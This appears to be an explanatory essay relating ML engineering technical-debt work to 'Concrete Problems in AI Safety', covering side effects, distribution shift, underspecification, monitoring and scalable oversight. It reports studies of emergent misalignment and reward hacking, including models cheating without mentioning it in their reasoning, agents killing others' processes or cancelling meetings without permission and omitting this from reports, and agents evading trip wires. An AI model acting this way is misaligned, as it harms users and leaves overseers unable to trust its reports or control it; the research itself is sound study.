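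Amodei and colleagues had already noted a more basic difficulty, that doing nothing is not always passive. A robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the trick with the vase by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed damage. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any step means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as damage by comparison.

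The measure of distance can also fail. If it only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all possible states to measure how many the agent had made harder to reach. Combined with the step-by-step baseline, this measure avoided all three bad incentives they tested for.

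### Where the two problems meet

Entanglement occurs when a developer's change disturbs the system, whereas a side effect occurs when the system's action disturbs the world. This affects who can notice the damage. Repairing the thermometer raises the model's error from 0.33 to 1.33, so anyone who keeps measuring that error will see the damage. When the robot breaks the vase, its reward goes up, so measuring the reward more often would never reveal the loss.

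The undeclared consumer is the borderline case. Suppose a click model overestimates every rate by a fifth, and another team has been filling a newsletter with ads whose estimates exceed 6%. An ad with a true rate of 5.5% gets an estimate of 6.6% and goes in. Once the owners correct the model, the estimate falls to 5.5% and the ad drops out. The correction reduces the model's loss but removes some of the newsletter's ads. This harms something the objective function leaves out, which is the definition of a negative side effect. Amodei and colleagues say that side effects stand in for what really matters, negative externalities. These are harms that fall on other people, in this case the newsletter team.

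Even if an engineer caused this harm, the same harm can occur without one, because many production systems retrain automatically. The training program then selects new weights that reduce the loss, which doesn't account for the newsletter, just as the robot's objective doesn't account for the vase. The practical differences between the two cases are larger. Engineers can usually restore the old model, although they can't undo every decision based on the new one. They can also find the consumers, because everyone who uses the output gets it through a channel that the owners could control with an access list, whereas a robot has no such list of what is in the room.

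The comparison with negative side effects therefore holds for undeclared consumers but not for entanglement as a whole. The thermometer case and the correction cascade damage what the team is trying to optimise, and an impact penalty would not help with either.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A later example of a local change with wide effects comes from large language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on only insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some it advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

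How far it spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their measure is

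shift = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the change. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its shift. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched. Each combination had only one training run, and other language models did the grading.

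The damage was also easy to miss. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies had used, although the broader test found more discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. This supports the debt paper's advice to check changes slice by slice.

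A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave differently on other tasks. Anthropic researchers reported this in 2025 for models trained in the company's own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models readily learned to cheat, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could frame a colleague for a violation. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their random seed, did so 65% and 39% of the time. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed when it learned to cheat from hints in its prompt.

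Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer pattern in a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to. A sentence in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the wider change, even though the model still cheated. (Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.)

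Jose and Stastny then tried to provide the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers suggested that it had learned this idea. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The intended improvement had made the later result worse, as repairing an input to a machine learning system can.

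None of these three teams relates its results to the debt papers, so the comparison with entanglement is an inference. It fits in one important respect: the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so developers cannot adjust one behaviour in isolation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some direct support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, while others point to the intentions that the training data imply or to the training process itself.

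Emergent misalignment also resembles a side effect. The fine-tuning objective covers one task and doesn't measure anything else the model does, just as the robot's objective leaves out the vase. A common safeguard has the form of an impact penalty. Developers reduce the reward in proportion to the distance between the new model's outputs and the original's, so the original model serves as a starting-state baseline. Golechha and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty and found that most models still learned to cheat, and that under a strong penalty, models more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

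### Agents that damage other work

The best recent evidence on side effects in the original sense comes from language models that operate computers. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Concrete Problems* on this point, has 268 test cases built around a single kind of conflict. An agent receives an ordinary request that needs a resource, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room, but another program is already using that resource for useful work. The agent can stop the other program but hasn't been given permission to.

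In one case, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to start a training job on the computer's graphics processor. The agent found that a live server process was using the processor's memory, killed it, started the job and reported only that training was running. In another case, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client and mentioned only the new booking. Both happened in isolated test environments, so no real users lost anything.

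Across 17 models, the agent completed its task and left the other one broken in 44.5% of runs. In nearly a third of those runs, the agent's final message didn't mention the conflict or how the agent had handled it. Every case was designed to contain a conflict, so these figures don't show how often agents do such damage in ordinary use.

The figure is lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an October 2026 study, gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Without those requests, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%.

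The same study found that unauthorised changes were about twice as common when records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or a customer's email with a matching internal ticket. The rate was 22.1% for records linked within one tool and 21.0% for records linked across tools, compared with 9.4% for isolated records. This is only a correlation, but it suggests another way that the engineers' problem of entanglement is related to the safety researchers' problem of side effects, since an agent has more to disturb when systems are tightly connected.

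Ordinary tests of coding ability would miss most of this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can destroy a live system's login credentials and still pass every test, because it has completed the task it was given.

### Where impact penalties stand

Impact penalties have not become a standard defence against such damage. The exact method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed compares every possible state with every other, which they acknowledged was impractical beyond gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The designer must calculate the best achievable result for each goal, and the method provides no principled way to set the penalty's strength. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as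 limited to relatively simple environments.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. It replaces the calculated goals with scores from other models or simple checks, and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent makes mistakes.

Most of the new work measures side effects instead of penalising them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which pairs each coding task with an automatic test for harm, lists four other benchmarks from the same year that cover unsafe side effects of coding agents. *HarvestBench* (2026) is the closest to the vase example in "Concrete Problems". It tests whether an agent will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

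Developers have also used plain instructions to limit side effects. In its October 2025 Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. A language model can understand such an instruction without any formula for distance, which removes much of the difficulty that Amodei and colleagues described. But the agents that Xie and colleagues tested often recognised that another task was using the resource and stopped that task anyway. An explicit instruction to avoid affecting existing tasks made this less common but did not eliminate it.

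## Silent drift and distributional shift

A model can start to fail silently even if no one changes it, because the world that supplied its training data has changed. Entanglement and side effects, by contrast, start with an action by an engineer or an agent. Both papers raise the problem of silent failure, and *Concrete Problems* explicitly builds on the 2014 debt paper in discussing it.

### What goes stale

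Suppose an engineer sets the spam filter's threshold by hand. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more genuine mail. The engineer tries a few values and settles on 0.8, so the filter blocks any email that the model rates as more than 80% likely to be spam.

Later the team retrains the model on a fresh sample. One message in ten was spam in the old sample, and half are in the new one, although spam and genuine mail each look just as they did before. The new model multiplies the odds of spam by nine for every message, so an email that used to score 0.4 now scores 0.86, and the filter blocks it. If half of all mail really is spam now, the new score is correct. But if the team just happened to collect more spam, the filter has started to block genuine mail, and the threshold would have to be 0.97 to block the same messages as before.

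Sculley and colleagues observe that resetting such thresholds by hand across many models is slow and brittle. They suggest letting the system learn each threshold from labelled examples held out from training. In the example, this works only if the held-out mail has the same share of spam as the mail people receive.

A model's inputs can also change. An unstable data dependency may come from another learned model that retrains on its own schedule, or from a table that a program recomputes from recent data, such as one that sorts words into topics. It may also belong to another team, which can change it at any time. Even an improvement can do damage, as with the repaired thermometer. The common defence is to freeze a copy of the table and use it until somebody has vetted a newer version. But a frozen table can become outdated (one from 2019 might still classify "corona" as a beer), and the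 team has to maintain several versions of the same signal.

Correlated inputs are harder to spot in advance. Suppose that for every degree above 20, a kiosk sells ten extra ice creams and the chemist next door sells one bottle of sunscreen. A model can predict the extra ice cream sales from temperature alone, from sunscreen sales alone, or from both equally, and all three versions fit past data perfectly. Then the chemist stops stocking sunscreen. On the next 30-degree day, the kiosk sells 100 extra ice creams, but the models predict 100, 0 and 50 respectively.

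The engineers warn that many learning methods split the credit equally between correlated inputs, or even pick the one that isn't the cause. In 2014 Sculley and colleagues discussed this problem under changes in the external world and called such correlations "another source of hidden debt". A year later they listed correlated inputs among the underutilised ones, which a team can find by removing one input at a time and checking whether accuracy falls. At the kiosk, that test would show that either input could be removed, but not which one to keep.

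### From one distribution to another

Amodei and colleagues state the problem more formally. A model trains on one probability distribution, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*. A distribution here is the range of cases and how often each occurs. The developers have plenty of labelled data from p₀ but little or none from p*. They want the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input.

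The second aim matters because a model outside its training data is often both wrong and confident. A classifier may give a mistaken diagnosis so confidently that no doctor reviews the case. An agent may wrongly decide that a region is short of electricity and overload the grid. The cleaning robot, which has never encountered a pet, may try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also points out that safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot uses its own vision system to check whether a route is clear, unfamiliar surroundings can cause errors in that check as well as in the rest of the system.

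Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of clean recordings wrong and 40% of noisy ones. The developers collected mostly clean speech, but the customers work in a noisy factory, so the error rate there will be much higher than on the developers' data.

| | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 40% | |
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Share of real use | 10% | 90% | 36.5% |
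| Weight | 1/9 | 9 | |

The developers measure an error of 8.5% on held-out recordings, and the customers experience 36.5%. To close the gap without any new labels, the developers can make what statisticians call the covariate shift assumption. It says that the inputs *x* may become more or less common but that the right answer *y* for a given input stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

They can then correct the estimate by importance weighting, which multiplies the contribution of each old example by

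weight = p*(x) / p₀(x)

Noisy recordings are nine times as common in the factory as in the training data, so each gets a weight of 9, while each clean one gets 1/9. The weighted error is 0.9 × 1/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 40% = 36.5%. To find the weights, the developers only need to know how much of the factory's speech is noisy, which they can learn from unlabelled recordings. They can also retrain the model with the same weights, so that one noisy recording counts as much as 81 clean ones.

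The price is precision, because a few examples now carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss. As a share of the real sample it is the square of the average weight, which is 1 here, divided by the average squared weight:

1 / (0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9²) = 1 / 8.11, or about 12%

A thousand test recordings are therefore equivalent to only about 123 from the factory, and the estimate of 36.5% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a thousand factory recordings. If the training data were only 1% noisy and the factory 99%, the thousand test recordings would be equivalent to about ten. With no noisy recordings, there would be nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues therefore warn that the variance becomes very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close, which is when developers have the least need for the method.

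The assumption behind the method can fail without the warning that a small effective sample gives. Suppose the factory's owner wants transcripts in British spelling, and a fifth of the otherwise correct transcripts contain an American spelling such as "color". The recordings sound exactly as before, so the weights and the estimated error don't change. But those transcripts are now wrong, which raises the real error to 49.2%. Collecting more recordings would not help, because only labels could reveal the mistake. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption "untestable" for this reason, and they single out its untestability as a danger to safety because it can lead to silent failures.

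### Other assumptions

One alternative is to assume that the mix of answers changes while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. In the spam example, there was more spam, but it looked like the old spam. Developers can partly test this assumption without labels, because it must be false if no blend of the old spam and the old genuine mail resembles the new mail. However, the method needs a good model of what each kind of email looks like, and Amodei and colleagues cite a large literature in which such methods did very badly when that model was wrong.

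A different approach gives up on correcting the predictions and tries only to estimate how often they are wrong. Take two recognisers that each have to tell "stop" from "go", are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

When both recognisers are 80% accurate, they agree 68% of the time, and when both are 60% accurate, they agree 52% of the time. So if agreement falls from 68% to 52% in the factory, the developers can conclude, without labelling any recordings, that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. With three or more recognisers, the method no longer requires them to be equally accurate.

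Amodei and colleagues like this approach, which they call unsupervised risk estimation, because it might work even after very large shifts. A system that cannot answer correctly can still report that its error is high. But the approach also assumes that the recognisers' mistakes are independent. If the noise of the factory's machines makes "stop" sound like "go" to both recognisers, they will agree more often even as they make more mistakes.

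The paper also considers training on many distributions at once, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One of its authors had found that this worked for speech recognition. The paper says developers should still test the model on data quite unlike any of the training sets, and the model should still be able to recognise when an input is too unfamiliar for it to handle.

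### Machine learning with contracts

Programmers rely on contracts between the parts of a program. A sorting routine's contract is to take any list of numbers and return the same numbers in order, so its users don't need to know how it works. Amodei and colleagues suggest that machine learning systems should likewise satisfy a well-defined contract on their behaviour. They cite the 2014 debt paper for its list of ways existing systems fail to do so, and for the problems this causes in deploying and maintaining them at scale.

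"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the "extremely brittle implicit contract" of most machine learning systems the simplest and most important failure. Under this contract, good performance is certain only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that the paper describes as hard to check and rarely met. The speech recogniser came with such a contract: its error rate is 8.5% provided that nine recordings in ten are clean, but customers tend to hear only the error rate.

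The two accounts agree more closely here than anywhere else. They name the same failure, trace it to the same cause and describe it in the language of software design. But only *Concrete Problems* says that one broken assumption matters most. The 2015 debt paper treats outdated training data as one of several things that a check on live predictions might reveal.

Both groups used the idea of a contract. The same passage in *Concrete Problems* also cites a 2015 conference talk by Léon Bottou, the lead author of the Bing paper. In his summary, *Two Big Challenges in Machine Learning* (2015), Bottou wrote that machine learning components "tend to disrupt established software engineering practices" and named sound engineering principles for such components as the first challenge.

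The remedies differ, though. Engineers who freeze a table of words and topics are trying to keep the old contract by making the live input resemble the training input for as long as possible. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" instead favors systems that work under weaker contracts. For example, if the true relation is a straight line plus noise that averages zero at every input, an ordinary regression can find the line without any other assumption about the noise, and the line remains correct however the mix of inputs changes. A second proposal, reachability analysis, lets a system pursue its goal only as long as a known cautious policy could still bring it back to safety. A third is to alter a model after training so that it satisfies a chosen safety property.

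Weaker contracts also have a drawback. Amodei and colleagues wonder whether partly specified models can handle complex modern applications or are limited to simple settings and cautious predictions.

### Gradual change and sudden change

The shift to noisy speech was sudden in the factory, but Google's engineers would more often face such a shift gradually. Suppose the share of noisy speech rises from 10% to 90% by one percentage point a week, and the team labels a thousand new recordings every week. The error rises by at most 0.35 percentage points a week, so last week's figure is always nearly right, and the team can retrain the model as the speech changes instead of facing a jump from 8.5% to 36.5%.

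This is drift in the engineers' sense, and the team can still miss it because it is slow. With a thousand recordings, chance alone moves the measured error by about a percentage point from week to week, which is more than the drift does. Comparing each week with the one before would show nothing unusual for a year and a half, but comparing it with the launch week would reveal the trend within a few months.

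*Concrete Problems* mentions this version of the problem, in which data arrive continuously and the right answers change over time, but sets it aside for simplicity. The choice matters because retraining, the engineers' main remedy, depends on labels. An ad system gets a label for every ad it shows, but a robot that moves from a factory floor to an office may get its first label only after it has done damage, such as ruining a carpet.

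Some production systems get their labels much later than an ad system does. A bank that makes ten-year loans may wait years to learn whether its model still predicts defaults, and until then it is in much the same position as the robot's designers. Starting from either paper, it is therefore better to classify systems by how soon the labels arrive compared with the harm.

The accounts also differ over how problems should be detected. Sculley and colleagues rely on the people and alarms around a model, while Amodei and colleagues want the model itself to detect when its predictions may be unreliable and respond sensibly. It could ask a person for help, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. An agent has more options than a classifier because it can gather information. For example, it can move closer to a speaker whose command it can't make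 out, or try an uncertain chemical reaction on a small scale under controlled conditions. Amodei and colleagues knew of hardly any work on this in 2016.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) later separated the two aims, listing withstanding hazards ("Robustness") and identifying them ("Monitoring") as different problems. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

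### Equal scores, different models

The kiosk's models were equally good on all the available data, so the choice between them was arbitrary, yet they made very different predictions once the sunscreen was gone. Neither account dealt with this problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studied it in systems meant for real use. D. Sculley, the lead author of the debt papers, is the last of the paper's 40 authors.

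A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of the paper's simpler cases is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/*D*

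so early data can reveal this difference but not the two values behind it. With β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and with β = 0.45 and *D* = 4 it is the same. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 12%. In the paper's own simulation, settings that fitted the early data identically gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

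D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading cue improves a model's accuracy on the training data. One model for diagnosing skin cancer, for instance, learned to rely on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would do the same. Underspecification instead produces models that have the same training data and test scores but rely on different cues.

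To detect it, the researchers trained the same system many times, changing only incidental choices, chiefly the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They confirmed that the resulting models scored about equally on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out.

| System | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
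|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation between its gender associations and the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

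A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its performance on the stress tests. The pronoun results are the most striking because they show that a model can be accurate without relying heavily on gender stereotypes. Some copies relied on them much more than others, and the usual way of choosing a model would not have revealed the difference.

The medical evidence was more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the ordinary test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, most of the variation between copies within each skin type could have been due to chance. One skin type appeared to be an exception, but the researchers called that result exploratory.

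Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the copies typically differed from one another by two or three. Most of the drop was therefore ordinary distributional shift, which affected every copy, and underspecification accounts for the smaller part that varied by chance between copies. The researchers note that retraining with new seeds samples only some of the models the process could have produced, so the true range may be wider.

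D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" much as *Concrete Problems* does, for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and they treat a stress test as a way to catch a violation. Their study also complicates retraining, the engineers' cure for drift. If the random seed can change a model's behavior without changing its score, then each retraining may do so too, even when the new data are just like the old. They conclude that a stress test describes one trained model and not the method that produced it. A team that retrains every week would therefore have to repeat its stress tests every week.

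ResNet-50 and BERT are now far behind the best systems, so the figures in the table are out of date. The pattern reappeared in newer language models in 2026 experiments on emergent misalignment. In Golechha and colleagues' test with the trading assistant, changing only the seed made a large difference. Domingues and colleagues' models could also score the same on standard questions and behave differently elsewhere, though they were not all trained on the same data. Both teams were looking for misconduct, not errors on unfamiliar inputs, so their results are better evidence of underspecification than of how accurate current models remain under shift.

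Large language models also make the original definitions harder to apply. Importance weighting requires an estimate of how common each kind of input was in training, which is very hard to make for a model trained on much of the public internet. The seed experiment is also harder to repeat. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, but few developers would pay to train a frontier model five times to find out how much its behaviour depends on the random seed.

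## Production monitoring and scalable oversight

A team that wants to catch drift or a bad retraining has to decide what to measure while the system runs. Sculley and colleagues call this the key question and find it hard because a learning system should change as its data change, which leaves few fixed properties to test. They suggest monitoring prediction bias, action limits and upstream producers of data. All three require somebody who can tell good behaviour from bad without spending too much time or money, and scalable oversight is the problem of what to do when nobody can.

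### What the engineers watch

Prediction bias is a gap between what a model predicts and what happens. In a healthy system, the distribution of predicted labels should usually match the distribution of observed labels, so if a click model predicts 10% on average, about 10% of the ads it scored should get clicks. Sculley and colleagues call this check surprisingly useful, for instance when the world changes suddenly and the training data no longer reflect it. They concede that a null model, which ignores its inputs and always predicts the average, would pass.

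A model can even do worse than the null model and still pass. Suppose half of a site's visitors are new and click on 15% of ads, and the other half are returning and click on 5%.

| Model | Prediction for new visitors | Prediction for returning visitors | Average prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0.311 |
| Null | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| Reversed | 5% | 15% | 10% | 0.371 |

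The true click rate is 10% overall, so none of the three models shows any bias.

Engineers address this by slicing, which means calculating the bias separately for different parts of the data. Slicing by type of visitor exposes both bad models, but slicing by day of the week exposes neither if the mix of visitors is the same every day. A team can also slice by the prediction itself and check whether predictions of 5% come true 5% of the time. This catches the reversed model, whose 5% predictions come true 15% of the time, but not the null model, which always predicts 10% and is right on average. So slicing helps most when the team already suspects which cases the model confuses.

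An action limit is a cap on how much a system may do, such as how many bids it places or how many emails it marks as spam. The team sets the cap well above normal activity to avoid false alarms, and when the system reaches it, an alert fires and somebody investigates. Suppose a spam filter normally blocks about half of a company's mail and has a limit of 80%. If a fault makes it block everything, the alert will fire quickly. But if the fault makes it block genuine mail and let spam through, the total may hardly change and the alert may not fire, because action limits, like unsliced prediction bias, only check totals.

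Sculley and colleagues want teams to test and monitor upstream producers, the systems that supply a model's data, and to hold them to targets that take the model's needs into account. They also want any upstream alert to reach the model's own controls. If the model misses its targets, its consumers should be alerted in the same way, though this works only for consumers that the model's owners know about.

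Relying on a person to respond to alerts can be too slow. Knight Capital lost more than $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute wait for an engineer would have cost it more than $100 million. Sculley and colleagues therefore think automated responses are often well worth building, though they don't say what those responses should be.

### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai, Sculley and two other Google engineers, later turned this kind of advice into a checklist. It notes that earlier work on technical debt had named the problems but gave little advice on fixing them. The checklist has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a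 team with 6, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1, which means its system may have "serious holes in reliability". The paper rates a score above 5 as exceptional.

Many of the tests fill gaps in the earlier advice. One is for training/serving skew, which arises when different code calculates an input in training and in live use. The team logs a sample of live inputs and checks that both pieces of code give identical values. Breck and colleagues call this perhaps the most important test and one of the least used. Another test requires adequate quality on every important slice of the data, since accuracy can rise by 1% overall while falling by 50% in one country. New models should first serve a small share of traffic, a practice called canarying, and the team should rehearse going back to the previous model.

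In their checklist, Breck and colleagues also recommend comparing each new model closely with the previous one to catch sudden drops. They recommend looser fixed thresholds as well, to catch the gradual decline that week-to-week comparisons miss.

To try out the checklist, they interviewed 36 teams at Google. At most 80% of the teams used any given test. One team realised during its interview that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country. Several others had assumed that a larger team upstream or downstream would spot any problem. These interviews are better evidence than the debt papers offer, because they cover a known number of teams, all of which were asked the same questions. But all the teams worked at one company, and the paper doesn't show that teams with high scores had fewer failures.

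The test on proxies is the closest to the concerns of *Concrete Problems*. Engineers train models to reduce a loss, while companies judge them by engagement, revenue or user satisfaction. Breck and colleagues suggest deliberately giving a worse model to a small group of users to see whether these measures fall. The site in the example could serve the null model for a while and check whether sales drop as the loss rises from 0.311 to 0.325. If they do, the loss is a reasonable guide to sales over that range. The experiment can't show that the loss will remain a reasonable guide when a much stronger system optimises it, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

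It also requires a measure of success that the team can afford. One of the 36 teams had data so varied that paying people to label them was infeasible. The team wrote some simple rules and trained a model on the labels those rules produced. Human raters consistently preferred the model's results to those of the rules. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist has no adequate test for such rules, and that costly labels make several other tests hard to run.

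### When the true objective costs too much

Scalable oversight starts from the same difficulty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supposes that the cleaning robot's true objective is how happy its user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. Users can't spend hours on every training episode (one attempt at the task), so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A check for visible dirt would miss a broken vase or a mess under the rug, which a thorough inspection would reveal. Limited oversight therefore makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

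For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, or of the steps within them, but its performance in every episode counts. The rewards it sees may be chosen at random, or the agent may request them. The simplest approach is to learn only from the episodes where the agent sees its reward. If that is a tenth of episodes, an agent that normally needs 200 to learn a task will need about 2,000. The challenge is to bring that number back down to nearly 200 by also learning from the episodes where the reward is hidden.

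One way to do this is to find a proxy that predicts the reward and learn when to trust it. Suppose the robot cleans 1,000 rooms and leaves no visible dirt, but in 200 of them it has swept the mess under the rug. An inspector examines 100 rooms at random and approves 72 of the 80 where the robot removed the mess and none of the 20 where it hid it. From visible dirt alone, the robot can only predict a 72% chance of approval for every room. If it also considers whether it lifted the rug, it can predict a 90% chance for the rooms where it didn't and zero for the rooms where it did, even among the 900 that nobody inspected.

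Random inspection works less well for rare faults. If the robot had hidden the mess in only 10 of the 1,000 rooms, there would be about a 35% chance that the inspector examined none of them. An agent that can request rewards could ask about exactly those rooms, and Amodei and colleagues find this version the most interesting. They also suggest that rare but reliable rewards may encourage an agent to be open, because the agent needs the user's reaction as a guide to the real reward, and hiding a mess makes that guide worse. This argument assumes that the inspector looks under the rug.

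"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes starting with a pole balanced on a cart. The reward in such tasks is very simple, so an agent shown its reward in a random 10% of episodes should learn nearly as fast as one shown it in all of them. Atari games would come next, where the score on the screen is a nearly perfect proxy and the agent should need few direct rewards. Researchers could then make the problem harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. The last step would be a task with a complicated reward, such as robot locomotion, with a person supplying the few rewards.

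Amodei and colleagues consider two other approaches. In distant supervision, people give general information about the right behaviour instead of judging individual cases. For example, they might tell a language system that its sentences should contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards for completing their parts. The top-level agent can then manage with few rewards of its own. But a sub-agent may pursue its reward in ways that don't serve the agent above it, which recreates the original problem inside the system.

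"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests, as one approach to semi-supervised learning, training a model to predict the reward, and developers now train language models in much this way. People judge a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This extends human judgement to many more answers, but the learned reward is still a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes it as only a surrogate for an unknown true utility. Training inherits the surrogate's errors and also selects for them. If 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the highest score will on average score about 2.5 points too high. The review lists the question of when a proxy is safe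 to optimise as one of the field's open problems.

### Trip wires

The proposal in *Concrete Problems* that most resembles production monitoring is the trip wire, which appears under reward hacking. Designers deliberately leave a weakness in the system that an agent with the right objective would have no reason to exploit. If the agent exploits it, an alarm sounds and the agent stops. The designers of the cleaning robot might, for example, leave an editable file that appears to contain its score.

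"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that trip wires don't solve reward hacking but may reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. It warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do something less obvious. The absence of an alarm would then be much less informative. If one agent in ten would hack its reward and the trap catches 80% of those, an agent that hasn't set it off has only about a 2% chance of being a hacker. If most hackers recognise the trap and it catches only 10% of them, that chance is about 9%, close to the original 10%.

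### Expectations and standards

Monitoring compares a running system with an expectation somebody already has. The trip wire is a monitoring device, since its designers know in advance exactly what the agent shouldn't do. Oversight supplies a standard where no easily computed metric captures what people want. If the robot has swept dirt under the rug since its first day, a monitor based on its past behaviour won't detect anything unusual. If it learned from flawless inspections but its camera later comes loose, those inspections won't help, whereas a simple count of cleaned rooms might reveal the fault within the hour.

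Production monitoring and scalable oversight both depend on people's limited time. Breck and colleagues suggest that human raters periodically label some of a system's live inputs, much as an inspector would examine some of the robot's rooms. Monitoring uses the labels to check whether quality has fallen, while oversight uses them to define quality and trains the system to get good ones. A consistently generous rater would still notice a decline, but a robot trained on that rater's judgements would learn to do whatever the rater overlooks.

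### Monitoring as a safety problem

In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered parts of monitoring under its five problems rather than as a problem of its own. It discussed trip wires under reward hacking and the detection of unfamiliar inputs under distributional shift. Hendrycks and colleagues made monitoring one of their four research areas in 2021, and they used the word more broadly than the engineers had.

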